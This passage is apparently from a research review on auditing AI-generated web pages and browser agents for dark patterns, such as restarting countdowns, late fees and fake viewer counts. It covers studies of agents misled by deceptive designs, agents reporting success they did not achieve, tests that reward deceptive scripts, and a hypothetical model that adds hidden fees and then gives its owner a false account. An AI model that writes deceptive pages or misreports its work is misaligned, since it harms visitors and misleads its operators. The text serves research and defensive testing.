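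| Instructions in an unrelated place | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| Instructions spread over many pages | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Conflicting instructions | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The agent did best when a single page showed the whole problem. It did worse when it had to remember one page and compare it with another, and it missed most of the hidden information, which was often inside sections that open only after a click. These errors also distort the study's estimates of how common deceptive designs are. The agent reported hidden information on 21% of the completed sites outside the sample. If it made errors there at the same rate as in the sample, the true figure would be about 44%.

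All these results come from sites where the agent finished the procedure, which it did on 87% of the sample and 79% of the other sites. Browser Use reported success on 95% and 89%, because it counted some runs where the agent stopped partway through a form as successes. Crashes, timeouts and security checks such as CAPTCHAs caused about half of the failures. In another quarter, the agent reached the form but didn't reveal all of its fields. If deceptive designs are as common on the sites it didn't finish, the agent would find only about 65% of the deceptive designs in the whole sample.

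Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to flag sites for human reviewers, which seems right given how many designs the agent missed. They ran the agent on each site only once, so it isn't clear how often a second run would produce a different result.

### Designs that steer the auditor

An agent has to use a page to audit it, and the page may influence what the agent does. If a checkout has a pre-ticked insurance box, an agent that leaves it ticked may record the higher price as the normal one. An agent that clicks a disguised advertisement may leave the shop and never see the page it was supposed to examine. Sun and colleagues mention that dark patterns can manipulate agents, but none of their failure categories covers such manipulation, so they can't say how often it affected their audit.

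Ordinary browser agents are vulnerable to dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks with dark patterns, 600 generated and 100 from real websites. The dark patterns steered agents to the harmful outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that a single dark pattern diverted agents 41% of the time, according to Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*.

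A third study, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), found agents and people about equally vulnerable to deceptive designs. It used a browser extension to add these designs to 55 real websites as they loaded, creating 313 tasks such as ordering a pizza or finding a bus ticket. The 29 human participants thought they were in a study about online shopping, and 25 of them believed the designs came from the websites. People avoided 67.5% of the designs, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

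The averages hide large differences between types of design. The table gives the share that people and two of the agents avoided:

| Type of design | People | Browser Use with GPT-5 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually favoured button | 100% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Wording that shames the user | 85.3% | 93.9% | 82.9% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 69.0% | 83.9% |
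| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 42.9% | 44.1% |
| Option selected in advance | 44.1% | 36.7% | 24.1% |
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.6% | 14.7% |

The overall figure therefore depends on which designs the researchers include. This may be one reason *SusBench* and *DECEPTICON* gave such different results. The participants in *SusBench* were also young, well educated and used to shopping online.

The input an agent receives may also matter. Browser Use gives the model both a screenshot and a list of elements from the HTML, while OpenAI's agent uses only screenshots. The list helped with pop-ups because it included close buttons that were hard to see. It sometimes hurt with disguised advertisements because it included the button but omitted the small "Advertisement" label above it. Guo and colleagues based these explanations on the agents' records, and the differences between agents on any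 one type of deception could be due to chance. An auditor could still run both kinds of agent and check the pages where their results differ.

Hidden information was the hardest type both for these agents and for the one that audited data brokers. In *SusBench*, an agent avoided it only by opening the text that concealed a fee. Sun and colleagues suggest that the software open every collapsible section before the model makes a judgement. The agent then doesn't have to decide which sections to open, so the page has less chance to influence it.

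An agent misled by a website can also provide evidence of the deception. If a tester tells it to buy one lamp and nothing else, and a separate program finds insurance in the cart, the agent's record will show where the insurance came from. The program has to inspect the cart directly because the agent may report that everything went well.

### Training an agent to resist

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect agents with a second model, called an evaluator, which checks each click before it happens. The evaluator receives a screenshot, the task and the position of the proposed click. It judges the click to be legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and only a legitimate click goes ahead. In training, it earned a reward for each judgement:

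reward = γ, if the judgement is right

reward = −α × ω × γ, if the judgement is wrong

Here γ is the evaluator's confidence, between 0 and 1. The weight ω is 1 for blocking a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one. The factor α adjusts the penalty according to how clear the case is, for example when a click falls close to the edge of a button. If α is 1 and the evaluator is 90% confident, a right answer scores 0.9, blocking a legitimate click scores −0.9, and approving a deceptive click scores −9. When the researchers removed ω, the rate at which the evaluator approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

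In a second stage, another model studied the evaluator's mistakes and wrote a short set of lessons, which the researchers added to its instructions.

The agent UI-TARS improved most clearly. Without protection, it fell for a deceptive element in 23.5% of 200 tasks. With an evaluator based on the same model, this dropped to 1.5%, and its task completion rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. A smaller evaluator blocked every click on a deceptive element but lowered completion to 35.5%, probably because it also blocked too many legitimate clicks.

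Without protection, the other two agents fell for deceptive elements in only 2% and 4% of tasks, so they had little room to improve on this measure. But they also completed fewer than 10% of tasks, mostly because they clicked in places that did nothing. The abstract reports a 53.8% reduction in deception, which doesn't match the main result for any of the three agents.

The evaluator would be of limited use to an auditor. Zhang and colleagues tested it on static screenshots, which would not reveal the late fee in the offer box. Blocking a click also leaves no record of what the click would have done. An auditor would want the system to flag a suspicious click, then follow it in a separate copy of the page.

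### A detector with too little evidence

*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) describes DarkPatternDetector, a program that combines a crawler with fixed rules and a language classifier. It opens each page in a browser, scrolls, clicks, and measures features such as button size and the visibility of the close button. It also checks for behaviour over time, such as a delay of more than half a second accompanied by an offer to upgrade.

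To evaluate the program, Pandey collected 2,100 webpages, half of them with dark patterns that two experts had verified. Pandey reports that 91% of the pages the program flagged were deceptive, and that it found 88% of the deceptive pages. But the paper provides no link to the pages or the code, no comparison with another tool and no results for separate types of design. Despite its title, it also doesn't say that any of the pages were AI-generated. The reported figures are inconsistent too, since finding 88% of the deceptive pages means missing 12%, but the error analysis gives the misses as about 9%.

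Even if the results are right, the program's flags would be less reliable on ordinary websites. Half the test pages were deceptive, whereas Mathur and colleagues found dark patterns on about 11% of shopping websites. If 11% of pages were deceptive and the program made errors at the same rates, only about 56% of the pages it flagged would be deceptive.

Pandey's list of errors is more useful than the headline figures. The program sometimes flagged legitimate cookie notices, mistook slow networks for deliberate delays, and missed deceptive designs that appeared several clicks into a site.

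### Rewriting a page to make it fairer

A tool might be able to repair deceptive designs without identifying them first. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the code of a page with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They then gave the model its own result and asked again, up to ten times. They made the 26 test pages themselves, 22 with deceptive designs and four without, and repeated the whole process five times for each page.

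The best results came after three rounds. By then the model had completely removed the manipulation from 45% of the deceptive pages and partly removed it from another 24%. In 16% of cases it had broken the page, for example by inventing facts or deleting essential buttons.

The model sometimes replaced one deceptive design with another. For example, it removed wording that shamed users for declining an offer but greyed out one of the buttons so that it looked disabled. It also reversed the meaning of a confusing question, changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and added a promise, absent from the original page, that customers could cancel a subscription at any time.

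Schäfer and colleagues then wrote a longer instruction with 12 rules based on these mistakes. After three rounds with this instruction, the model had removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in 19%, and 3% of the results were broken or contained serious errors. This is a large improvement, but the researchers wrote the rules after seeing the model fail on the same pages. Only one person judged these results, while two had judged those of the short instruction.

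In a few trials on real websites, they copied an element's HTML from the DOM, had the model rewrite it, and pasted it back. They did not examine whether this often breaks a page's JavaScript. In the offer box example, it could easily disable the page. The new Remove buttons in a rewritten list would lack the functions that the script attached to the originals when the page loaded. The list might look fairer, but users could not remove anything from it, and the script would still add the late fee.

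A company that repairs pages automatically would therefore have to test each rewritten page as if it were new, and check that the products, prices and buttons still match the original. Some decisions also need information that the page doesn't contain. If a model deletes "Only 2 left" from a shop's page and the claim is true, the customer loses useful information.

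## Testing generated scripts for deception

Researchers have searched live websites for deceptive behaviour and have run AI-generated pages to find faults. However, no published tool seems to run AI-generated pages and systematically check whether their scripts mislead visitors.

In *Deception at Scale*, the expanded version of their audit of shop components, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that static components may not reveal deception that depends on JavaScript. They also note that tools for evaluating interactive artefacts had not yet covered deceptive designs. The two tools they cite, *ArtifactsBench* and the browser agent by Bian and colleagues, mainly check whether a page works.

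*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) adds misleading banners, redirected links and hidden state changes to shopping pages, but it uses them to test browser agents, not to inspect what models write. Pandey doesn't say whether the detector's test pages were AI-generated, and Krauß and colleagues described no set procedure for triggering each behaviour in their pages.

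### What WebRISE counts as safety

*WebRISE* compares itself with six other benchmarks for generated pages and is the only one marked as covering safety. Its safety checks cover seven areas: network requests, form input, file uploads, navigation, consistency of the page's state, safe use of the DOM, and slow replies or repeated clicks. One check looks for sensitive forms that lack protection against forged requests, and another looks for filters that don't match the results below them.

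GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate on these checks, at 41.3%, and most of the other models passed between 25% and 32%. The checks are useful, but none of the seven areas concerns deception, so a page could pass every check and still show a false deadline.

*WebRISE* also tests countdowns, but only for whether they work. Its instructions for writing contracts treat a timer as a temporary effect, not as a state of the page. They also forbid tests of behaviour that no requirement mentions. This rule makes sense in a functional benchmark, because a page shouldn't fail for lacking something nobody requested, but it means a contract won't check for a surprise fee unless a requirement mentions fees.

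The software could do more than its contracts require. Its browser agent can wait and refresh a page, and in one test it checks whether an unfinished post is still there after a refresh. The same two actions would reveal that the clock in the offer box restarts, but the software lacks a test oracle that counts the restart as a fault.

### How a functional test can reward deception

If the shop owner asks for a ten-minute countdown, a simple functional test opens the page, waits five seconds and checks that the clock has gone from 10:00 to 9:55. The offer box passes this test, but an honest page might fail it, because a countdown to the real end of the sale at six o'clock would show more than three hours.

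Testers often load a fresh page for each test so that one test can't affect the next. The countdown in the offer box then starts at its full time in every test, which looks correct. Testers can see that it restarts only if they compare two visits.

Other deceptive scripts can pass the same way. If the owner asks for a message showing how many people are viewing the lamp, a random number that changes every few seconds looks like a working counter. If the owner asks for a handling fee at checkout, a test may even require the total to rise to $46.99.

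This matters more if a developer uses the tests to train a model. A deceptive countdown that runs smoothly would earn the full reward, so the model would not learn to prefer an honest one. If the test passes only when the countdown starts at 10:00 on every visit, training would favour the deceptive version.

### Five behaviours to test

Each of these behaviours depends on the script, and a tester can observe all of them in a browser:

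| Behaviour | What the tester does | Evidence of deception |
|---|---|---|
| A timer restarts | Reloads the page and moves the clock forward | The full time returns, or the offer continues after zero |
| An activity message is false | Opens the page several times and traces the source of the number | The script picks the number at random or from a fixed list |
| A fee appears late | Compares the items with the total at every step | The total rises by an amount the page had not mentioned |
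| The page ignores a refusal | Inspects stored data and network requests after refusing | The page stores or sends the same data as it does after consent |
| A dismissed prompt returns | Closes the prompt, then keeps using the page and reloads it | The same prompt reappears for no new reason |

An activity message could come from two lines of script:

```js
const viewers = 5 + Math.floor(Math.random() * 20);
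get("viewers").textContent = viewers + " people are viewing this lamp";
```

A tester can check whether the viewer count is made up by replacing `Math.random` with a function that always returns 0.5 before the page's script runs. The page would then report 15 viewers on every visit, which shows that the number comes from the script. Opening the unmodified page ten times is a weaker test. It would give numbers between 5 and 24, but a real count would change too.

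Invented visitor counts are easier to detect in artefacts than on ordinary shop websites. A shop's number may come from a server that the tester can't inspect, a problem that limited Mathur and colleagues. A single-file artefact that sends no requests and has no other connection to outside data can't count its current visitors, so any live visitor count it displays must be invented. A message such as "35 people bought this lamp last month" could still be true, because the owner may have supplied the number.

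To test whether a page honors a refusal of tracking, the tester can open it in two fresh browser profiles, accept tracking in one and refuse it in the other, and compare what the page stores and sends. Some stored data is harmless, such as a record of the refusal that keeps the page from asking again on every visit. The tester should also record what the page stores and sends before either choice is made. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites studies in which websites installed tracking cookies before the visitor had consented, and others in which many sites kept collecting data after an explicit refusal.

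A request sent after a visitor opts out shows that data left the page, but not whether anyone used it. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* explains that websites often send advertising companies the usual request with a flag marking the visitor as opted out, and leave it to the recipient to discard the data. A tester can see the request and the flag, but not what the recipient does next.

*Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (2026) found persistent notifications or pop-ups in 28 of 30 mobile apps. To test a generated page for this pattern, a tester can close a prompt, keep using the page, and count how often the prompt comes back. The test has to allow for prompts that should return, such as a warning about unsaved work.

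Timing may also matter. Pandey's detector counts a repeated prompt as a warning sign if it appears more often as the user hesitates. A tester would need one run with quick clicks and another with long pauses to detect this pattern.

### The countdown in full

Waiting ten minutes for every countdown would be slow, but a tester can control the browser's clock. This test uses Playwright, a library for operating a browser from code:

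```js
const clock = () => page.textContent("#clock");

await page.clock.install();
await page.goto(url);
console.log(await clock());         // 10:00

await page.clock.runFor(60_000);    // one minute passes
console.log(await clock());         // 9:00

await page.reload();
console.log(await clock());         // 10:00 again
```

To simulate one minute, the tool has to fire the timer 60 times. The offer box subtracts one second each time its timer fires, so a tool that jumped ahead a minute and fired it once would leave the clock at 9:59 instead of 9:00.

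The reload keeps the browser's stored data, so a page that had saved the visitor's deadline would have continued from about 9:00. Instead, the countdown in the offer box starts again. The tester then runs the clock for another ten minutes and checks the rest of the page. The countdown shows 0:00, but both items have the same prices as before and every button still responds, so the offer is still available after its deadline.

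A model asked to stop the clock restarting might save the start time in the browser. The page would then pass the reload test, but the deadline could still be false. Four versions of the countdown show why a tester needs more than one check:

| Version | After a reload | In a new browser profile | After zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer box | Restarts | Restarts | Same offer |
| Start time saved in the browser | Continues | Restarts | Same offer |
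| A genuine ten-minute offer for each visitor | Continues | Restarts | Offer ends |
| One real end time for everyone | Continues | Continues | Offer ends |

The second and third versions differ only after the clock reaches zero. Both would pass a test that stopped at the reload. Both also restart in a new profile, so a tester who treated every such restart as deception would fail them both.

Changing the browser's clock doesn't change the clock on a shop's server. If the server determines when an offer ends, the page may show 0:00 while the server still correctly accepts the offer. The tester would then have to wait for the real deadline or use a test server whose clock can also be changed. This problem doesn't affect the offer box, which has no server.

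### The fee in full

To test for a late fee, a tester can calculate this amount at every step:

unexplained amount = total shown − items in the list − charges already disclosed

To test the offer box, the tester should first press Checkout with both items still in the list. The Remove fault also makes the total wrong, so removing an item first would make it unclear which fault caused the error.

| Action | Items in the list | Total shown | Unexplained amount |
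|---|---|---|---|
| Open the page | $42.00 | $42.00 | $0.00 |
| Press Checkout | $42.00 | $46.99 | $4.99 |
| Reload, then remove the lamp | $12.00 | $42.00 | $30.00 |
| Press Checkout | $12.00 | $46.99 | $34.99 |

The second row shows the fee alone. The last row combines the same $4.99 fee with $30.00 for a lamp the visitor no longer wants. A tester who saw only the last row would know that the total was wrong, but not that the page had two separate faults.

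An honest shop may also add a charge late, because delivery or tax can depend on the buyer's address, which the shop doesn't have when the page opens. Reading the script helps distinguish such a charge from a deceptive one. In the offer box, the fee is a fixed number in the code and doesn't depend on anything the visitor enters, so the page could have shown it from the start. The fee also has no label, so the visitor can't tell what it is for even after it appears.

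To repair the fault, the model could list a handling charge of $4.99 under the two items and show a total of $46.99 as soon as the page opens. The visitor would pay the same total, but the unexplained amount would be zero at every step. A test that checked only the final price couldn't distinguish the repaired page from the original.

### What the tests can't settle

Some claims on a page are about the shop, and interacting with the page can't prove them. The countdown test shows that the offer box stays on the page after the timer reaches zero, but not whether the shop will take it down tonight. Checking that would require visiting again later, reading the shop's price history or asking the owner.

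A message that only two lamps are left has the same problem. A tester could try to put three lamps in the cart. If the page accepts them, the message becomes doubtful. But the shop may take orders for goods it hasn't received yet, so the tester can only confirm whether the message is true by checking the shop's stock records.

An auditor also can't tell from the page whether the owner asked for the restarting clock or the model added it unprompted. The conversation with the model would usually show this, so assigning responsibility requires the conversation as well as the code.

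A page may also behave differently during a test from how it behaves for ordinary visitors.

### Where a deceptive design comes from

A model may repeat a design that was common in its training data. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which deceptive websites enter training data, models reproduce their designs in new pages, and those pages may later enter the training data too. The paper also warns that someone could deliberately make deceptive pages more likely to be collected for training.

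The audit by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation, because deceptive designs were common even when the instructions gave no goal. The results from Krauß and colleagues also fit, because their participants never asked for a particular deceptive design. But neither study examined training data, and later training that rewards attractive or persuasive pages could produce the same designs. An experiment could separate these explanations by training similar models with and without deceptive pages in their data.

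Sometimes the operator, the person or company that runs the page, asks for a deceptive design. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies a similar problem in chat assistants, where an operator's hidden goal can influence the advice customers receive. The paper notes that the operator is the system's owner, not an attacker. A security test that looks for outside attackers would therefore miss the problem.

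The audit provides some evidence about how operators' goals affect deception. Business instructions with nine rules, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned carts, raised the share of deceptive components, although none of the rules asked for deception. The result doesn't show how often models would agree to an explicit request for a false deadline.

The third possibility is that a model deliberately deceives people for a purpose the operator didn't give it. None of these studies tests for this. If a model explains that a red button will create urgency, this shows only that it described the button as persuasive. ChatGPT also told participants why it was adding scarcity messages, which is poor evidence that it planned to hide something from them. The evidence would be stronger if a model repeatedly added a hidden fee against the owner's instructions and then gave the owner a false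 account of the page.

Whether all three count as dark patterns depends on the definition. Cuvin and colleagues require an intention to deceive or manipulate, which distinguishes a dark pattern from accidental bad design. A false clock that a model copied without anyone wanting it might not qualify. Gray and colleagues' definition covers it because they look at the effect on the user. Their approach suits browser tests better, since a tester can observe a page's effect on a visitor but not anyone's intention.

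The remedy still depends on the source of the deceptive design. If a model copies the design unprompted, a developer can change the model's training or default instructions to make this less common. Those changes may not help if a shop specifically requests the design. The model would then have to refuse, or the shop would have to face some penalty.

### A proposed severity index

*Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes an audit that would rank AI design tools by the deceptive designs they produce. It would compare a coding agent such as Cursor, a visual generator such as v0 and a website builder such as Framer AI. Each tool would make 50 designs for each of four types of request, 600 in total. The types are a neutral request, one with a business goal, a creative one and an openly manipulative one, such as asking for a cancellation process that is as difficult as possible.

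The manipulative condition is a good addition, because it would measure how tools respond when an operator asks for deception. Lin would then give each tool a Deception Severity Index, or DSI:

DSI = Σ (fᵢ × sᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the number of deceptive designs at severity level i, and sᵢ is the weight of that level:

| Level | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Cancelling is as easy as signing up | 0 |
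| Medium | Repeated pop-ups, wording that shames the user | 1 |
| High | Hidden terms, forced registration | 3 |
| Critical | Items added to a cart, a free trial that becomes paid without warning | 5 |

The restarting clock in the offer box would probably count as medium and the late fee as critical, so the box would score 1 + 5 = 6. This score is more informative than a count of two deceptive designs because it gives more weight to the fee, which costs the visitor money.

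The ranking could depend heavily on the weights, though. If one tool produced 40 medium designs and another produced nine critical ones, their scores would be 40 and 45, and the second tool would look worse. If the critical weight were 4 instead of 5, the second tool would score 36 and look better. Lin gives no evidence for the exact weights. The sum also grows with the number of designs tested, so comparing studies would require an average per design.

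A larger problem for detecting scripted deception is that no step in Lin's proposed pipeline involves pressing a button, reloading the page or waiting. The pipeline works from a screenshot of each design and, where available, its source code. Software would measure contrast and the sizes of opposing buttons, and search for wording such as "countdown" or "offer expires". People would then review the designs the software flagged.

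This could miss the offer box, because its code contains neither "countdown" nor "offer expires". A broader search would probably catch "Offer ends in", but it would also flag honest deadlines, which a reviewer with only a screenshot couldn't distinguish from false ones. The fee appears in the source as `42 + 4.99`, without the word "fee". If the software missed the fee, no person would review it, and the score would fall from 6 to 1.

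The proposal has no results yet, so these problems are still easy to fix. Lin also recommends "Ethical Unit Tests" that check whether opposing actions are equally easy. Such a test could run in a browser and, for example, compare the number of clicks needed to join a membership scheme with the number needed to leave.

### A study with matched pages

To measure how well a tester detects scripted deception, researchers need pages they already know to be honest or deceptive. They could make these in pairs, one honest and one deceptive, that are as similar as possible apart from a single behaviour. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses this approach for misleading charts, changing only the chart within each pair and keeping the task, available actions and scoring the same.

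For the countdown, both pages could show the same clock when they open. One would keep its deadline after a reload and end the offer at zero, and the other would restart its clock. Twenty pairs for each of the five behaviours would make 100 pairs. The templates in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* could help with some of these, because they let researchers change a pop-up's message, labels and colours without changing how the rest of the page works.

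A tester should get credit for a pair of pages only if it flags the deceptive one and passes the honest one. A program that flagged every countdown would catch all the false ones but get no credit, because it would also flag the honest ones. Random guessing would get both pages right in about a quarter of the pairs.

The researchers would also need pages with ordinary faults, such as the Remove button that leaves the total unchanged. Otherwise a tester might score well by calling every fault deceptive.

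Matched pages measure how well the tester works, but not how often models write deceptive scripts. To measure that, the study would need a second set of pages that models had written in response to ordinary requests. This set should include types of component with very different risks, because in the audit by Chen and colleagues, all 72 deal banners had a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels.

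People would have to label these pages carefully. Chen and colleagues' annotators disagreed a lot at first, and agreement improved only after the team refined the definitions. The team counted a design only if at least two annotators had identified it. Peng and colleagues had three people outside the research team judge each case without knowing which model had made the page or what the automatic judge had decided. A study of deception could do the same, and give the annotators a recording of the page in use, its script and the facts about the shop.

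It would help to ask annotators separately whether a page misleads visitors, whether it works as requested, and whether the owner asked for the misleading part. A page could then be labeled both functional and deceptive. At ten minutes a page, three people would need about 100 hours in total to each label all 200 pages.

Testers should examine each page several times, on different dates and at different network speeds, using a new browser profile for some runs and a returning visitor's for others. They should also record which script statements ran and report "could not test" as a separate result.

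### When most alarms are wrong

A tester that does well when half the pages are deceptive would, like Pandey's detector, be less reliable in ordinary use. Suppose a company tests 1,000 generated components, 10% of which are deceptive. The tester catches 80% of the deceptive ones (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the honest ones (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
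| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms, or about 47%, are correct. The tester wrongly flags a small share of the honest components, but there are nine times as many honest components as deceptive ones. In the study with matched pairs, about 89% of the same tester's alarms would be correct.

The 10% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often generated scripts are deceptive. The component audit couldn't measure this, because its components had no scripts.

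A study needs an especially precise estimate of specificity. If a tester correctly passed 90 of 100 honest pages, its true specificity could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. In the example, between 34% and 60% of its alarms would be correct. Testing 900 honest pages with the same pass rate would narrow the range for correct alarms to about 43% to 53%, so a study should include many more honest pages than the matched pairs provide.

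Running the test twice and accepting only repeated alarms could help. If the errors were independent, 64 deceptive and nine honest components would raise an alarm both times, so about 88% of the alarms would be right. The tester would also miss 36 deceptive components instead of 20. But many errors wouldn't be independent. A tester that mistakes a genuine ten-minute offer for a false one will probably do so again, so the company would learn more by having someone read the script or ask the shop.

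Reviewing all 170 alarms by hand would take about 28 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000 components. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the 830 components that raised no alarm, because the company would otherwise have no way to estimate how many deceptive components the tester had missed. A sample of 100 would contain two or three of them on average.
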